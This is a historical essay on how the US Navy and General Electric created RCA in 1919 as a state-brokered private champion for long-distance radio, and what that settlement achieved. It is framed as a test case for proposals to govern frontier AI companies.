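# Is a state-brokered private champion a workable model for governing frontier AI? The 1919 radio settlement and today's proposals

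## What is a state-brokered private champion, and why did radio get one?

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was a private company that General Electric, a major American electrical manufacturer, founded in October 1919 at the urging of the US Navy. The Navy wanted long-distance radio in American hands and had just failed to persuade Congress to put it under naval control. Howeth (1963), in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*, records that the new company capped foreign voting stock at 20 percent and let a naval officer sit in on its board meetings. Some current proposals for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them, are similar. RCA's record is complete, so it is a useful test of whether a company that the state helps create, but does not own or run, is a workable way to govern such a technology.

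### The champion and its alternatives

A state-brokered private champion is a privately owned company that a government helps to create, or favours, so that it will serve a national purpose. Officials may block a sale or promise their support, but shareholders put up the money and managers run the business. Germany did something like this before the United States. In 1903 the Kaiser ordered two groups of German radio firms to merge into Telefunken. *The Continuous Wave* (Aitken, 1985) describes the merged company as a deliberate counterweight to the British Marconi company.

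American officials had the concept in 1919 too, though some disliked it. That August, Franklin D. Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, told a Senate subcommittee that he still preferred government ownership. The second-best course, he said, was "to have the government back a private corporation giving that corporation a monopoly". He expected British Marconi to get control of any such monopoly before long.

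Roosevelt preferred state operation, in which the government owns and runs the technology. His superior, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels, wanted the Navy to own every commercial radio station while private firms continued to design and build the equipment. Under full nationalisation, the government would also have taken over the firms, including their factories, patents and staff.

Regulation leaves several private firms to compete under rules that a legislature writes. The United States had a weak version of this in the Radio Act of 1912, which made stations apply to the Department of Commerce for a licence. The Act's limits became clear when the Secretary of Commerce hesitated to license a German-controlled station at Sayville, on Long Island, which a company chartered in New York owned on paper. The attorney general advised that the Act gave the Secretary no authority to refuse an applicant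 from an eligible class.

In a public-private consortium, governments and companies build or control a technology together through a joint body. In 1919, President Woodrow Wilson proposed a similar arrangement, though it included no companies. Five Allied powers would jointly hold the undersea cables they had taken from Germany. The other powers rejected the proposal.

| Model | Who owns | Who runs | Who decides | Who can punish |
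|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-brokered private champion | Private shareholders | The company's managers | The board, after hearing what officials want | Courts, under general law such as antitrust; officials, by withdrawing contracts or support |
| State operation | The government | A government department | The head of that department | The legislature, through budgets, hearings and impeachment |
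| Regulation of competing firms | The shareholders of each firm | Each firm's managers | Each firm, within statutory limits | A regulator and the courts, through fines or loss of a licence |
| Full nationalisation | The government, after taking over the firms | Managers whom the government appoints | The government as owner | The government, by dismissing managers; the legislature |
| Public-private consortium | Governments and companies jointly | A joint staff or the member companies | A council of the members | The members, under their founding agreement |

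Real arrangements are messier than the table, but it shows an odd feature of the champion. The government has a national purpose in mind for the company, yet may have no specific legal power to enforce it. Congress cannot impeach the chairman of a private company, whereas Daniels later faced threats of impeachment for buying radio stations without its approval.

### What long-distance radio was for

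Radio in 1919 meant wireless telegraphy, not yet broadcasting to the public. Operators exchanged Morse code between ship and shore, or between pairs of large stations on opposite sides of an ocean. The ocean service competed with undersea telegraph cables. Anyone with a suitable receiver could listen in, which people had long thought was radio's great weakness.

The First World War showed that this could also be a strength. American officials sent daily news dispatches from a station at Tuckerton, New Jersey, to Lyons in France, and French agencies passed them on to much of Europe. News of Wilson's Fourteen Points, his programme for the peace, reached European newspapers by radio. The parties also made first contact over an armistice by radio, calling the German station at Nauen, near Berlin, because no working cable led to Germany in 1918. The Navy had been interested in radio from the start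 because it could reach ships at sea, which cables could not.

The earliest transmitters worked by sparks. Each spark set off an oscillation that quickly died away, an effect Aitken compares to striking a bell. A train of these oscillations spread its energy over many frequencies, so spark stations interfered with one another and receivers had trouble picking out one signal. A continuous wave keeps a steady strength and occupies a single frequency. By 1914 informed engineers agreed that the future of radio lay in continuous waves, and they had three ways of producing them.

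The alternator was a rotating generator, similar in principle to those that supplied homes and factories, but fast enough to produce current at radio frequencies. Ernst Alexanderson developed it at General Electric. His standard prewar model delivered only 2 kilowatts and sold mainly to experimenters. A 50-kilowatt machine went into the Marconi station at New Brunswick, New Jersey, in 1917, and a 200-kilowatt one followed in September 1918. Even the smaller machine gave better round-the-clock transatlantic service than the station's original 350-kilowatt Marconi spark set. It carried nearly all the transatlantic radio traffic for a time when winter storms flattened the antennas at two other stations and the transmitter at a third burnt out.

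The arc transmitter, which the Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen patented in 1903, produced a steady oscillation with an electric arc burning in a gas that contained hydrogen. The Federal Telegraph Company of California built increasingly powerful versions for the Navy, from 100 kilowatts in 1913 to a pair of 1,000-kilowatt units for a station near Bordeaux. These ratings measured input power, at most half of which reached the antenna. The arc had been used heavily for years, but the alternator held its frequency better, gave a purer signal and could send Morse faster.

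The third device was the vacuum tube, a glass bulb with most of the air pumped out, in which one electrode controls the flow of electrons between two others. A tube could amplify a faint signal or generate its own. In 1914 tube transmitters were still largely experimental and too weak to send signals across an ocean. White notes in *Big Business and Radio (1915-1922)* that they made the alternator obsolete within a few years of RCA's founding.

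The alternator was the best long-distance transmitter available in early 1919, but the American lead was slight. German and French engineers had alternators of their own. British Marconi had none, and had stayed with spark for so long that one of its engineers admitted to Alexanderson in 1915 that it must get alternators or get out of business. According to Aitken, the American advantage in alternators lay less in patents than in General Electric's skill at designing and making them. The Navy therefore could not buy the alternator as it had bought Federal's arc patents in May 1918, for $1.6 million, to keep them from Marconi. It needed General Electric's cooperation.

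### British cables and the Marconi company

The Navy cared who bought transmitters because of wartime experience with British control of the cables. British firms owned most of the world's undersea cables, and the leading company that made and laid them was British. British capital also controlled most of the supply of gutta-percha, the natural plastic that insulated the cables. Many routes ran through British territory, where officials could delay, read or stop messages in an emergency.

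Britain and its allies cut Germany's cables in the First World War, most of them within hours of the declaration of war. In 1917 the British intercepted the Zimmermann telegram, a German offer of alliance to Mexico. Germany had sent it over American diplomatic cables, which Wilson had allowed it to use, so the episode showed how exposed American lines were as well as helping to bring the United States into the war. American merchants complained that British censors delayed their telegrams or leaked them to competitors. Walter Rogers, Wilson's adviser on communications, pointed out that a promise of secrecy would not solve the problem, because a rival gains something just from knowing that two firms are exchanging messages. British officials denied the charges, and Aitken judges that conclusive proof of misuse was hard to obtain, but the charges were widely believed in the United States.

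Arthur Balfour, the British foreign secretary, had a good reply to the American complaint. He said at the Paris Peace Conference that American companies owned or leased every cable across the Atlantic except the one Britain had captured from Germany. Aitken agrees that Wilson's advisers overrated British dominance. But American ownership was little protection when a cable came ashore in Britain. Western Union was an American company, and its president told senators in 1921 that it had handed over all its telegrams entering or leaving Britain to the British authorities. He believed its British landing licence left it no choice. Radio avoided this problem because a signal could go straight from New Jersey to France.

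Radio would offer that escape only if Britain did not dominate it too, and American officials thought Britain might. The largest radio operating company in the United States was the Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America, or American Marconi, a subsidiary of the British Marconi company. It had absorbed its main American competitor in 1912. British investors, including the parent company, held a majority of its voting stock. *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963) reports that when a federal agency demanded an affidavit that US citizens owned more than half the shares, the company could not provide one. According to the magazine *Radio Broadcast*, its American directors admitted that they had never found majority British ownership quite satisfactory.

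It is less clear whether the British owners directed the company. Edward Nally, its general manager, insisted that they did not, and Aitken thinks that by 1917 this may have been close to the truth. The parent company was not an arm of the British state either. It saw itself as a worldwide business, and a General Electric executive who went to London in August 1919 found that the authorities there very much disliked the company. The US Navy gave these distinctions little weight. It had quarrelled with Marconi for years, at first because the company would only lease its equipment and refused to exchange messages with other makers' stations.

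### Why the Navy did not simply keep radio

When the United States entered the war in April 1917, the Navy took control of the country's private radio stations and closed those it did not need. It then began buying stations. In November 1918, after the armistice, it paid $1.45 million for American Marconi's 45 coastal stations and the sets on 330 ships, without authority from Congress. By the end of that year it owned nearly all the stations it was running except Marconi's high-power transoceanic stations, which it would have to give back. Navy Secretary Daniels asked Congress to make the system permanent, and hearings on his bill opened on 12 December 1918. One congressman rebuked him for spending public money on stations after the committee had refused to back the purchase. Commercial companies and amateurs opposed the bill, the Republicans had just won both houses of Congress, and wartime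 control of the telegraphs had made government ownership unpopular. On 16 January 1919 the committee voted unanimously to shelve the bill.

That vote left the Navy with poor choices. If it handed the ocean stations back, American Marconi would again be the dominant firm, and this time it might have alternators. No other American company could compete with Marconi across the oceans. Congress could have dealt with ownership by statute. A version of the bill that the same committee heard in January 1917 would have limited foreign shareholding in radio companies and barred foreigners from serving as their officers, but war intervened before Congress could pass it.

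The Navy was partly to blame for this. It had spread its orders over many small suppliers and often ignored their patents. Aitken suggests that steadier buying might have built up a strong American firm years earlier, much as Germany had done with Telefunken. Howeth writes that after the vote, Navy officials other than Daniels shifted their support to a strong commercial company under American control, though Roosevelt, at least, was still arguing for government ownership in August. The Navy's new director of communications and the head of its radio division did not share Daniels's policy, and in April 1919 they went to General Electric, which was negotiating to sell alternators to Marconi.

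### Who builds frontier AI

In December 2026 a few privately owned US companies build the most capable AI models, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in front. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. Unlike the Navy in 1919, a US government that wanted a champion in AI would start with several leading firms that are already American.

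## How was the 1919 settlement made, and what was in it?

Marconi and General Electric reopened their talks about the alternator at the end of February 1919. By late March the two Marconi companies were ready to order at least 24 of the 200-kilowatt machines at $125,000 each, 14 for the American company and 10 for the British. General Electric would not grant the exclusive rights they had also wanted, but the order would have had much the same effect. General Electric expected to build at most two machines a month, so according to Aitken no other customer could have hoped for one before the summer or autumn of 1921.

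The two sides could not agree on royalties. General Electric asked for 7.5 percent of the gross revenue of each transmitter, then came down to 5 percent. Marconi's negotiators refused to pay any royalty and offered $1 million in cash instead, which General Electric did not accept. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, describes that offer as a contribution to development costs, which he puts at over $1 million. Aitken found a much lower figure in General Electric's papers. Edmund Edwards, who ran the company's radio sales, estimated in June 1919 that the company had spent $550,000 on the alternator and recovered none of it. Edwards's figure is the better one because he was writing at the time, for a superior who needed the number. Howeth's figure may have come from the amount Marconi offered.

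By Edwards's figure, $1 million would have repaid the development cost nearly twice over, so General Electric wanted more than to recover its money. Ernst Alexanderson, the alternator's designer, estimated that a 5 percent royalty would bring in $370,000 a year, and his department had been spending $200,000 a year on radio. General Electric's executives also suspected that Marconi would buy alternators but make little use of them, because it had so much money invested in spark equipment. Under a royalty contract, they could at least see what each station was earning.

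On 31 March Edwards suggested trying Western Union instead. He then drafted one last counter-offer, with royalties that started at 1 percent, but General Electric never showed it to Marconi. RCA later described the deal as finished and stopped only by the government. Aitken rejects this account because the General Electric men closest to the talks were the least sure that they would succeed. The Navy was about to ask General Electric to give up Marconi, its only large customer, but the two companies had failed to agree for four years.

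### The Navy steps in

The Navy's formal involvement began in February, when it asked to borrow Alexanderson to look at the speed control of the alternator at its Sayville station. Owen Young, General Electric's vice-president and general counsel, was inclined to agree, but his colleagues thought the Navy was after free advice and made him take a harder line. On 29 March he wrote to Franklin Roosevelt, who was running the Navy Department while Secretary Daniels was in Europe, and mentioned that General Electric was negotiating to sell Marconi a substantial number of high-power transmitters. Aitken takes this as a warning that the Navy needed to hurry if it wanted to intervene. Roosevelt replied on 4 April, asking the company to settle nothing before a conference, which they set for 11 April.

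Lieutenant Commander Stanford Hooper, who headed the Navy's radio division, did not wait for it. He already knew about the talks from his friend Edwards, to whom he had been hinting since the winter about a "big proposition" for General Electric. In February he had told Daniels that the Navy needed a more senior officer to deal with the companies, and had suggested Rear Admiral W. H. G. Bullard as director of naval communications. Bullard took up the post around the start of April. Hooper briefed him, telephoned Edwards, and got a meeting in New York within days.

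There was probably only one meeting, on 8 April, although Howeth counts two, one with Young on 7 April and a larger one the next day. The participants later gave several different dates, but Aitken settles the matter using General Electric's letters. On the evening of 7 April, Bullard and Hooper were still on the train from Washington, going over what Bullard would say.

Bullard spoke first the next morning, appealing to the General Electric executives as patriots not to sell alternators to either Marconi company and arguing that the sale would give Britain a lasting hold on world communications. Young replied that Marconi was practically the only large customer in sight, and asked how the company was to earn anything on the machine. Bullard had no answer that morning. Hooper later said this was deliberate, since he wanted the idea of a new company to come from General Electric.

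After lunch the chairman, Charles Coffin, joined them and Hooper made the proposal himself. General Electric would sell its alternators to a new American operating company. The Navy would do what it properly could to get that company a monopoly of long-distance radio, and would help the company win concessions abroad. The Navy might also let the company use Navy patents. On 9 April General Electric told Marconi, without giving a reason, that the talks were over.

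### Did President Wilson ask for it?

Young later said that Bullard had taken him aside during the lunch break and told him, as a "state secret", that President Wilson personally wanted General Electric to keep the alternator from Marconi. By his account, Young told only Coffin and his own wife, and he did not speak of it in public until 1929, when senators were asking how RCA had come about. Cary Grayson, Wilson's former doctor, testified at the same hearings.

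In Howeth's account, Wilson was having breakfast in Paris with the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, when an officer brought in a telegram and Lloyd George remarked on the importance of radio. On a drive afterwards, Wilson told Grayson to remind him of a message for Young about protecting American rights in radio. By 1929 neither Wilson nor Bullard was alive to confirm any of this. Howeth believes it, partly because Roosevelt's letter of 4 April suggests to him that the Navy Department already had an order from above. But Roosevelt was answering Young's letter of 29 March, which is enough to explain what he wrote.

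Aitken is more doubtful, with good reason. Hooper remembered Bullard saying in April 1919 that Grayson had told him only that there was something important in the radio situation and that the president wanted him to look into it. Neither Bullard nor Grayson knew what it was. In a lecture published in 1923, Bullard said he first heard officially of the Marconi talks a few days after reaching his office in Washington, and he did not mention Wilson. Grayson's diary has no entry about the episode. The Navy had also chosen Bullard in February, before the breakfast in March. When officials drafted a contract that spring, Roosevelt struck out a passage that credited the government with suggesting the new company. A wish for secrecy could explain the deletion, but it would be odd if the president had ordered the project.

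Hooper's account is also a later recollection, and he made some effort to ensure that historians gave him credit. Young supported his claim in a 1922 letter, calling him "the initial and inspiring influence" behind RCA, but by then RCA badly needed the Navy's goodwill. The early histories offer little independent evidence. Archer's *History of Radio to 1926* (1938) uses Young's version, which Aitken traces to a 1937 interview with Young. In the preface, Archer thanks Young, Hooper and Edward Nally of American Marconi for their personal help, and says he gave his drafts to industry veterans to check.

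Aitken's interpretation is the most likely. Wilson's advisers had been sending him memoranda about British cables, and he passed on a general wish that someone should look after American interests in radio. Hooper supplied the specific focus on the alternator and General Electric, and Bullard combined this with Wilson's wish in what he told Young. Young was an experienced negotiator and could have probed the story, but it suited his company not to. If this is right, the RCA plan came from Hooper, a lieutenant commander, and the president played only a small part in it.

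### The draft contract

Hooper and Bullard had promised more than they could deliver. General Electric's patent lawyer, Albert Davis, went to Washington on 10 April to put the promises in writing. A draft of 11 April committed the Navy to urge Congress to give the new company a federal charter, with the sole right in the United States to high-power radio communication.

General Electric itself cut the clauses that gave it a monopoly. Young had consulted William McAdoo, a former treasury secretary who was by then a lawyer in New York, and McAdoo's partner advised the change. The naval officers had been willing to defend the clauses before Congress. Aitken thinks the lawyers were wise, because the clauses would have stirred up hostility and General Electric's real strength was that nobody else could build its alternator.

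The last draft of the contract, which Aitken dates to 3 May and reprints, no longer has the Navy's promise to press for a monopoly. Howeth dates the finished draft to 30 May and says it contained the promise, but both points seem to be wrong. Daniels was already discussing the contract with General Electric on 23 May, and Howeth's description fits the April drafts.

The last draft still gave the company a lot. It divided radio into two fields. The government would keep its own messages over any distance and the coastal stations that communicated with ships, and the company would get commercial long-distance traffic. The government would also permanently assign the company enough wavelengths, protect them from interference, and transfer to it the Navy's arc patents, as well as German patents the government had seized during the war.

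In return, the draft contract required the company to make every reasonable effort to build and run an international chain of stations, to carry government messages first and at a discount, and to keep its stations fit for use in war. Neither the company nor General Electric could make a radio agreement with a foreign company without the Navy's written consent, except as General Electric's existing contracts required. The government could also buy the company out, paying $5 million plus a 5 percent royalty on gross receipts for its original long-wave patents and goodwill, and fair value for the rest. The contract would have run until 1945.

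### Daniels refuses

Daniels was on his way home from Europe in early May and did not know what was in the contract. Roosevelt was willing to sign it as acting secretary before Daniels arrived, and Davis urged the Navy to settle the matter before then. Bullard drafted a cable asking the chief of naval operations, who was in Paris, for authority to proceed. Roosevelt changed the cable so that it only gave information, because a request might cause delay.

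Hooper undid this himself by cabling his chief, Admiral Griffin, a description of the contract and asking for instructions. He had never told Griffin about the plan. Griffin took the cable straight to Daniels, who ordered everyone to wait until he returned.

At a meeting with General Electric on 23 May, Daniels said that he disliked the appearance of monopoly and still thought government ownership necessary. He wanted to consult the cabinet and congressional leaders before acting. Howeth says that Daniels claimed full authority to sign the contract, while Aitken says he doubted that he could act without the consent of Congress. He never submitted the contract. Its supporters tried to give him the power to act through a rider to the naval appropriations bill, but that failed.

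Howeth blames Daniels for failing to support his subordinates. Aitken asks why Daniels should have supported officers who had pursued a policy that he never authorised and that contradicted his own. Aitken's view seems fairer, and it also means that General Electric had given up its customer on the word of officers who could not bind the Navy, let alone the government.

### Hooper's threat

By June General Electric had neither a sale to Marconi nor a contract with the Navy. Young wrote to Bullard on 16 June, hinting that the company might go back to its normal business. Davis wanted the Navy either to endorse what Bullard had said or to admit that General Electric was free to sell.

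Hooper met Young on 15 July and made the second course look unattractive. The Navy would soon have to return the New Brunswick station, which housed the best transmitter in the country, to American Marconi. Hooper said the Navy would remove the alternator and store it at the Brooklyn Navy Yard, although it was nominally still General Electric's property. Young pointed out that this would stop all commercial radio traffic with Europe, and Hooper agreed. He added that if the government's patent board asked the Navy which side it favoured in a dispute over vacuum tubes, the Navy would have to name General Electric's rival, Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T.

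Aitken thinks Hooper was pressuring both companies by showing General Electric that it might lose official favour if it reopened the Marconi talks, and American Marconi that it had no future under British ownership. The threat soon ended when Daniels agreed, at a meeting on 21 July, to leave the alternator where it was, though he would not promise to return the station before a formal peace.

At that meeting Young informed Daniels of the plan for a new company but did not ask for his approval. Young and Davis also told Bullard that they would probably have to sell some alternators to British Marconi. Bullard had pleaded with them in April not to do this, but now he only hoped that they would not sell the machines all over the world, and wanted them to get a traffic agreement in exchange. He apparently no longer minded much if the British had alternators too, since an American operating company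 was on the way.

Hooper recalled talking with Young in the corridor after one of these meetings, probably the one on 21 July. Young did not see how General Electric could go ahead without Daniels's approval. "You don't need that charter," Hooper told him. He said the company had the patents and the alternators, and could get the stations by taking over those already in the country. He added that no competitor could get going in less than two years, and Young agreed at once.

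Hooper took credit for the decision, but General Electric was already close to making it. Under a plan of 19 June, which covered the federal contract in a couple of lines, the company would welcome a contract but go ahead without one. On 12 July General Electric and American Marconi drafted an agreement to work together on buying out the British company.

General Electric did get one favour from Daniels without a contract. Howeth reports that while the charter was undecided, Daniels promised the company that the Navy would not let Federal Telegraph build arc transmitters for commercial use. The Navy owned the arc patents, so it could hold back the alternator's main American competitor by refusing permission.

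### Buying out the British

Young had begun talking to Nally, American Marconi's general manager, on 12 May. At first Nally thought his company should buy out its British parent and carry on alone. Young wanted American Marconi's staff and stations for the new company, because General Electric knew how to build transmitters but had never run a message service. Nally had little alternative while the Navy was so hostile. By 17 June he was willing to deal on fair terms, provided no single interest controlled the new company.

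He and Davis sailed for London at the end of July to bargain with Godfrey Isaacs, British Marconi's managing director. They expected Isaacs to be eager, since he needed modern transmitters. But Isaacs saw that the Americans had a more urgent need, which was to buy British Marconi's 364,826 shares in its American subsidiary. Young could not satisfy Washington unless General Electric bought all of them. Isaacs asked for £2 a share.

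Under a preliminary agreement of 5 September 1919, General Electric was to pay British Marconi $2,212,738 for its shares in American Marconi, after deducting $735,000 that British Marconi owed for the British Empire rights to General Electric's radio patents. The shares therefore cost $2,947,738, or about $8.08 each. They had sold for no more than $4.50 in New York that spring, and General Electric's comptroller had valued them at $6. At $4.50 a share, General Electric would have paid about $1.3 million less. In Aitken's words, British Marconi's stockholders "collected the rent that American nationalism created". General Electric paid this premium without any contribution from the government.

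The two sides also agreed to divide patent rights by territory. British Marconi got exclusive use of both companies' patents in the British Empire, and RCA got the same rights in most of the Western Hemisphere.

The 364,826 shares were only about 18 percent of American Marconi's 2 million, though Howeth calls them a controlling block. Individual investors in Britain held far more, and General Electric needed their votes for the merger. Isaacs also used this as leverage, refusing to recommend the deal to the European shareholders until he knew that Nally would be the new company's president. When the news reached Washington in October, officials and congressmen worried that Marconi was taking over General Electric's radio business instead of the other way round. Young assured them that the company would have a chairman who could speak for all of it and convey the government's views, and he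 later took the job himself. The first board was to have eight directors, four from General Electric and four from American Marconi.

RCA was incorporated in Delaware on 17 October 1919, with almost no business of its own. American Marconi's shareholders approved the transfer of their business to RCA on 20 November, by 1,192,092 votes to 6, and RCA opened on 1 December. It had no factory. Under an agreement with General Electric, it would sell General Electric's radio equipment and buy its own equipment from General Electric. It took over the stations when the Navy gave them up on 1 March 1920, and brought in the other large patent owners through agreements in 1920 and 1921.

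### What RCA's articles contained

RCA had an ordinary Delaware company charter, which gave it no federal privileges or duties. Any terms that survived from its bargain with the Navy therefore had to be in its articles of incorporation. Howeth identifies three articles that concerned the government. The table compares them with the draft contract.

| Subject | Draft contract, April to May 1919 | RCA's articles, as Howeth describes them |
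|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | In April, a Navy promise to urge Congress to grant sole rights; by 3 May, only permanent wavelengths and protection from interference | Nothing |
| Patents | Cross-licences: government patents to go to the company, with licences for the government in its own field | Nothing |
| Foreign ownership | US citizens or corporations to hold at least 80 percent of the voting stock | Foreigners to vote no more than 20 percent of the stock |
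| Nationality of staff | US citizens as policy-making officers, and as operators at stations in the United States | US citizens as directors and officers |
| Government at board meetings | A representative with a right to notice and to speak on matters affecting the government, but no vote | Government participation as far as the directors might vote advisable |
| Foreign agreements | Navy's written consent required | Nothing |
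| Government messages | Priority for up to 10 percent of the company's business, at no more than 75 percent of commercial rates | Nothing |
| War and buyout | Stations available to the government in war; a right to buy the business at any time | Nothing |

The limits on foreigners survived almost intact, but nearly everything else disappeared, including the duties the government could have enforced. The patent exchange was not revived later either. RCA asked for a licence to the government's patents, more than 140 of them, but would not accept the Navy's condition that it license its own patents in return.

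The 20 percent limit probably had some immediate effect. Foreign investors other than British Marconi held about 953,000 American Marconi shares that autumn, and each became one common and one preferred share in RCA, both with a vote. RCA initially issued roughly 6.2 million shares to the two sets of owners, so foreigners who kept their holdings would have had about 30 percent of the votes without the limit. RCA gave them special "foreign share certificates", which let them keep their investment but not all of the influence that would normally have come with it.

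Under the draft contract, the secretary of the navy or the president would have chosen the naval representative, and the company would have had to notify that person of every board meeting. The article instead let RCA's directors decide whether the government should take part at all. They decided that it should, and one of the board's first acts was to invite Wilson to name a naval officer, of captain's rank or above, to present the government's views on radio at meetings of the directors and stockholders. The Navy nominated Bullard, and Wilson approved the choice on 14 January 1920.

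Howeth writes that Bullard attended 29 of the 32 meetings between that date and 28 July 1931. The second date must be wrong, because Howeth says elsewhere in the chapter that Bullard had died by 1929. It may be a slip for 1921, since 32 meetings would be about right for a new company's first year and a half but very few for eleven years.

Bullard almost certainly had no vote. The draft contract had expressly denied the government's representative a vote, and RCA's invitation was only to present views. Bullard attended as that representative, not as one of the directors the two companies had chosen.

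## Did the settlement buy security without state operation?

RCA's articles gave the government almost nothing it could enforce, so whether the settlement made the country more secure depends on what RCA did afterward. Officials in 1919 wanted American stations free of foreign control, reliable service for the government, a stronger American position abroad, and stations the country could use in wartime. RCA did well on foreign control and service. Its record abroad was mixed, and in wartime the government had other ways to get what it needed.

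### Foreign control of American stations

British Marconi sold its stake in November 1919 and did not regain it. Aitken reports that the company also promised not to buy into RCA before 1945 without RCA's written consent. For this one firm, that was stricter than the 20 percent limit on foreign votes. American Marconi also acquired the station at Tuckerton, New Jersey, from the Compagnie Générale, which controlled French radio, for cash and an annual rent.

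But the change was smaller than it looks. British Marconi had assured the US government some years earlier that it would not vote its American shares, and it needed special consent to vote them even for the merger. The staff hardly changed either. Howeth quotes a remark that American Marconi's people noticed only a new company name on their pay cheques, and Hooper thought RCA had kept too many of them. When Nally gave up the presidency in December 1922 to represent RCA in Europe, Hooper jibed that this would bring him closer to "his master's voice", but the remark is not evidence that London still gave the orders.

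The protection was also incomplete, because RCA's articles applied only to RCA. A foreign company could still charter an American subsidiary and apply for a station licence, as the Germans had done at Sayville. Young himself complained in December 1921 that Congress had passed no law to prevent this.

### Service at home

RCA opened its British service on 1 March 1920, the day the Navy gave up the stations. The dates below come from RCA's *Annual Report of the Directors* (1924), and most of the notes come from Aitken.

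| Circuit | Opened | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1 March 1920 | Used the alternator at New Brunswick |
| Hawaii and Japan | 1 March 1920 | Began with old Marconi spark equipment |
| Norway | 17 May 1920 | Used new alternators at Marion, Massachusetts |
| Germany | 1 August 1920 | Also ran from Marion |
| France | 14 December 1920 | Ran from New Brunswick at first |
| Italy | 10 August 1923 | Italy's first direct link with the United States |
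| Poland | 4 October 1923 | Poland's first direct link; alternators at both ends |

The date for Japan may be too early. Lloyd Espenschied, a radio engineer whom Aitken quotes, recalled that the Marconi station in Hawaii had never sustained a commercial service with Japan, and RCA started with the same equipment.

Traffic nevertheless grew quickly, from 7 million paid words in 1920 to 22.5 million in 1922. In 1923 RCA carried about 30 percent of transatlantic messages, competing with some 17 cables, and half of transpacific messages, competing with only one. It charged 17 cents a word to London when it opened. The cable companies had charged 25 cents for more than thirty years, and in April 1923 both sides settled on 20 cents.

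The Navy had wanted radio in large part as a second route alongside the cables. RCA reported that it kept its Japanese circuit open through the earthquake of September 1923 and took on extra traffic when the Pacific cable failed. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, wrote in his annual report for that year that radio supplemented the cables "both in peace and war". RCA reprinted the passage in its publicity booklet *Why America Leads in Radio* (1924).

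The government put no capital into RCA. General Electric and American Marconi's shareholders supplied the original assets, AT&T paid in $2.5 million in 1920, and at the end of 1923 RCA had no bonds or notes outstanding. Ocean traffic brought in $3.2 million that year, up from $2.1 million in 1921. But RCA had also begun selling radio sets to the public, and over those two years ocean traffic, the service the Navy had wanted, fell from 51 percent of RCA's gross income to 12 percent.

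Hooper privately believed that Congress would rescue RCA if the company got into serious financial trouble. He kept this belief from Young, and it was never tested. If he was right, taxpayers bore a risk that did not appear in any budget.

State operation did not end, either. The Navy kept Sayville and went on running its own high-power stations. RCA made state operation unnecessary only for commercial traffic.

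### The American position abroad

In November 1919, RCA agreed to supply British Marconi with alternators for use in the British Empire at cost plus 2.5 percent. British Marconi bought two and installed them at its station in Carnarvon, Wales, in 1921. The British therefore got the machine that Bullard had begged General Electric not to sell them, and RCA made almost no profit on the sale.

The sale was less of a defeat than it sounds. A two-way service needs a good transmitter at each end, and British Marconi had built its Carnarvon station with a spark transmitter, so RCA's customers gained from the sale. Two machines also gave Britain far less than the lasting hold on world communications that Bullard had warned of. But if the sale did no harm once an American company owned the American end, keeping the alternator from Britain had mattered much less than the Navy said.

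Young had also asked for exclusive traffic arrangements. British Marconi would pass all its messages for the United States to RCA, and RCA would pass its messages for Marconi's territory to Marconi. These arrangements protected RCA from American rivals but also made it a close partner of the firm the Navy had wanted to shut out.

The Navy's ambitions were greatest in South America. Hooper wanted a "Monroe Doctrine of Radio", after the nineteenth-century policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas. Under the November 1919 agreement, which partly met this aim, RCA and British Marconi would put equal money into a South American company, but RCA would name five of its nine directors and choose its managers. French and German firms, however, already had concessions in Argentina, and no South American country had enough traffic for more than one station. In October 1921 Young agreed to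 a consortium of four equal partners: RCA, British Marconi, the Compagnie Générale and the German firm Telefunken.

The partners handed their South American radio rights to a board of trustees. Each firm named two trustees, and an American with no connection to RCA chaired the board. He could break a tie, or veto a majority decision that he thought unfair to the minority. A committee of four, with one member for each partner's country, would run each station. The South American countries had no seat on the board or the committees.

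The veto was weaker than Howeth and Aitken conclude. Howeth writes that it gave RCA control of the consortium, and Aitken that the trustees could do nothing without American approval, but the chairman could block only what he judged unfair and could not use the veto to get a station built. RCA had been promised a majority in 1919 but had only two of the eight votes, so even with the chairman's casting vote it needed at least one partner on its side.

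The Navy's view of this is less clear. Howeth writes that Hooper and Bullard favoured a joint company and that the Navy approved it. But letters Aitken quotes show that Hooper opposed it by December 1921, when he warned Young that exclusive contracts abroad would lead to an international pool that submerged each country's interests. Perhaps Hooper changed his mind when he saw the terms.

In August 1923, Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, said over an RCA broadcasting station that the company's "allegiance is to the United States alone". But that December he privately advised the secretary of state that the consortium was not a genuine American interest and did not deserve the government's protection.

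The State and Commerce departments sided with Young, who had the better practical case because the Europeans were already there. By the end of 1923 RCA had run successful tests with the consortium's station at Monte Grande, in Argentina, and expected to start commercial service within months. RCA could also call on American diplomats. In 1915 the State Department had refused to help RCA's predecessor, American Marconi, win South American concessions because of its foreign ties, but in October 1921 it had Hooper help RCA negotiate with the French. The American position had therefore improved, although the Navy had wanted something closer to dominance than to an equal share.

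### How the alternator lost its value

President Harding opened RCA's showpiece station, Radio Central, on Long Island on 5 November 1921. RCA had planned a ten-square-mile site with five alternators and a twelve-spoke antenna, and meant the station to reach any part of the world at any hour. The next month, American amateurs showed that short waves could cross the Atlantic.

Engineers had believed that only long waves could cover such distances. Alexanderson compared them to ocean swells, which cross seas while ripples soon die out. Carnarvon used a wavelength of 14,000 metres and Tuckerton 16,800, and an antenna had to be a substantial fraction of the wavelength. Stations therefore needed very tall towers and a great deal of power, which only a large company could afford. This part of the radio spectrum also had room for only about twenty stations, so the first firms to occupy it held a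 scarce resource.

Short waves removed these barriers. They can reach distant receivers by reflecting off the electrically charged upper atmosphere, and Aitken writes that an amateur with one kilowatt could now do what RCA and Marconi had been trying to do with 200. The alternator was of little use for this because a rotating machine could produce such high frequencies only with great difficulty, while vacuum tubes produced them easily.

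RCA had suspended further work on Radio Central by 1923. General Electric shipped its last two large alternators to Brazil in 1924 and received no more orders. Those two came back for scrap three years later. General Electric had built about twenty in all, fewer than the two Marconi companies had once been ready to order. Twelve went to RCA and two each to Britain, Poland, Sweden and Brazil. According to Merrill's *Radio Corporation of America (RCA) Origin and the Navy*, some of the machines ran into the 1940s.

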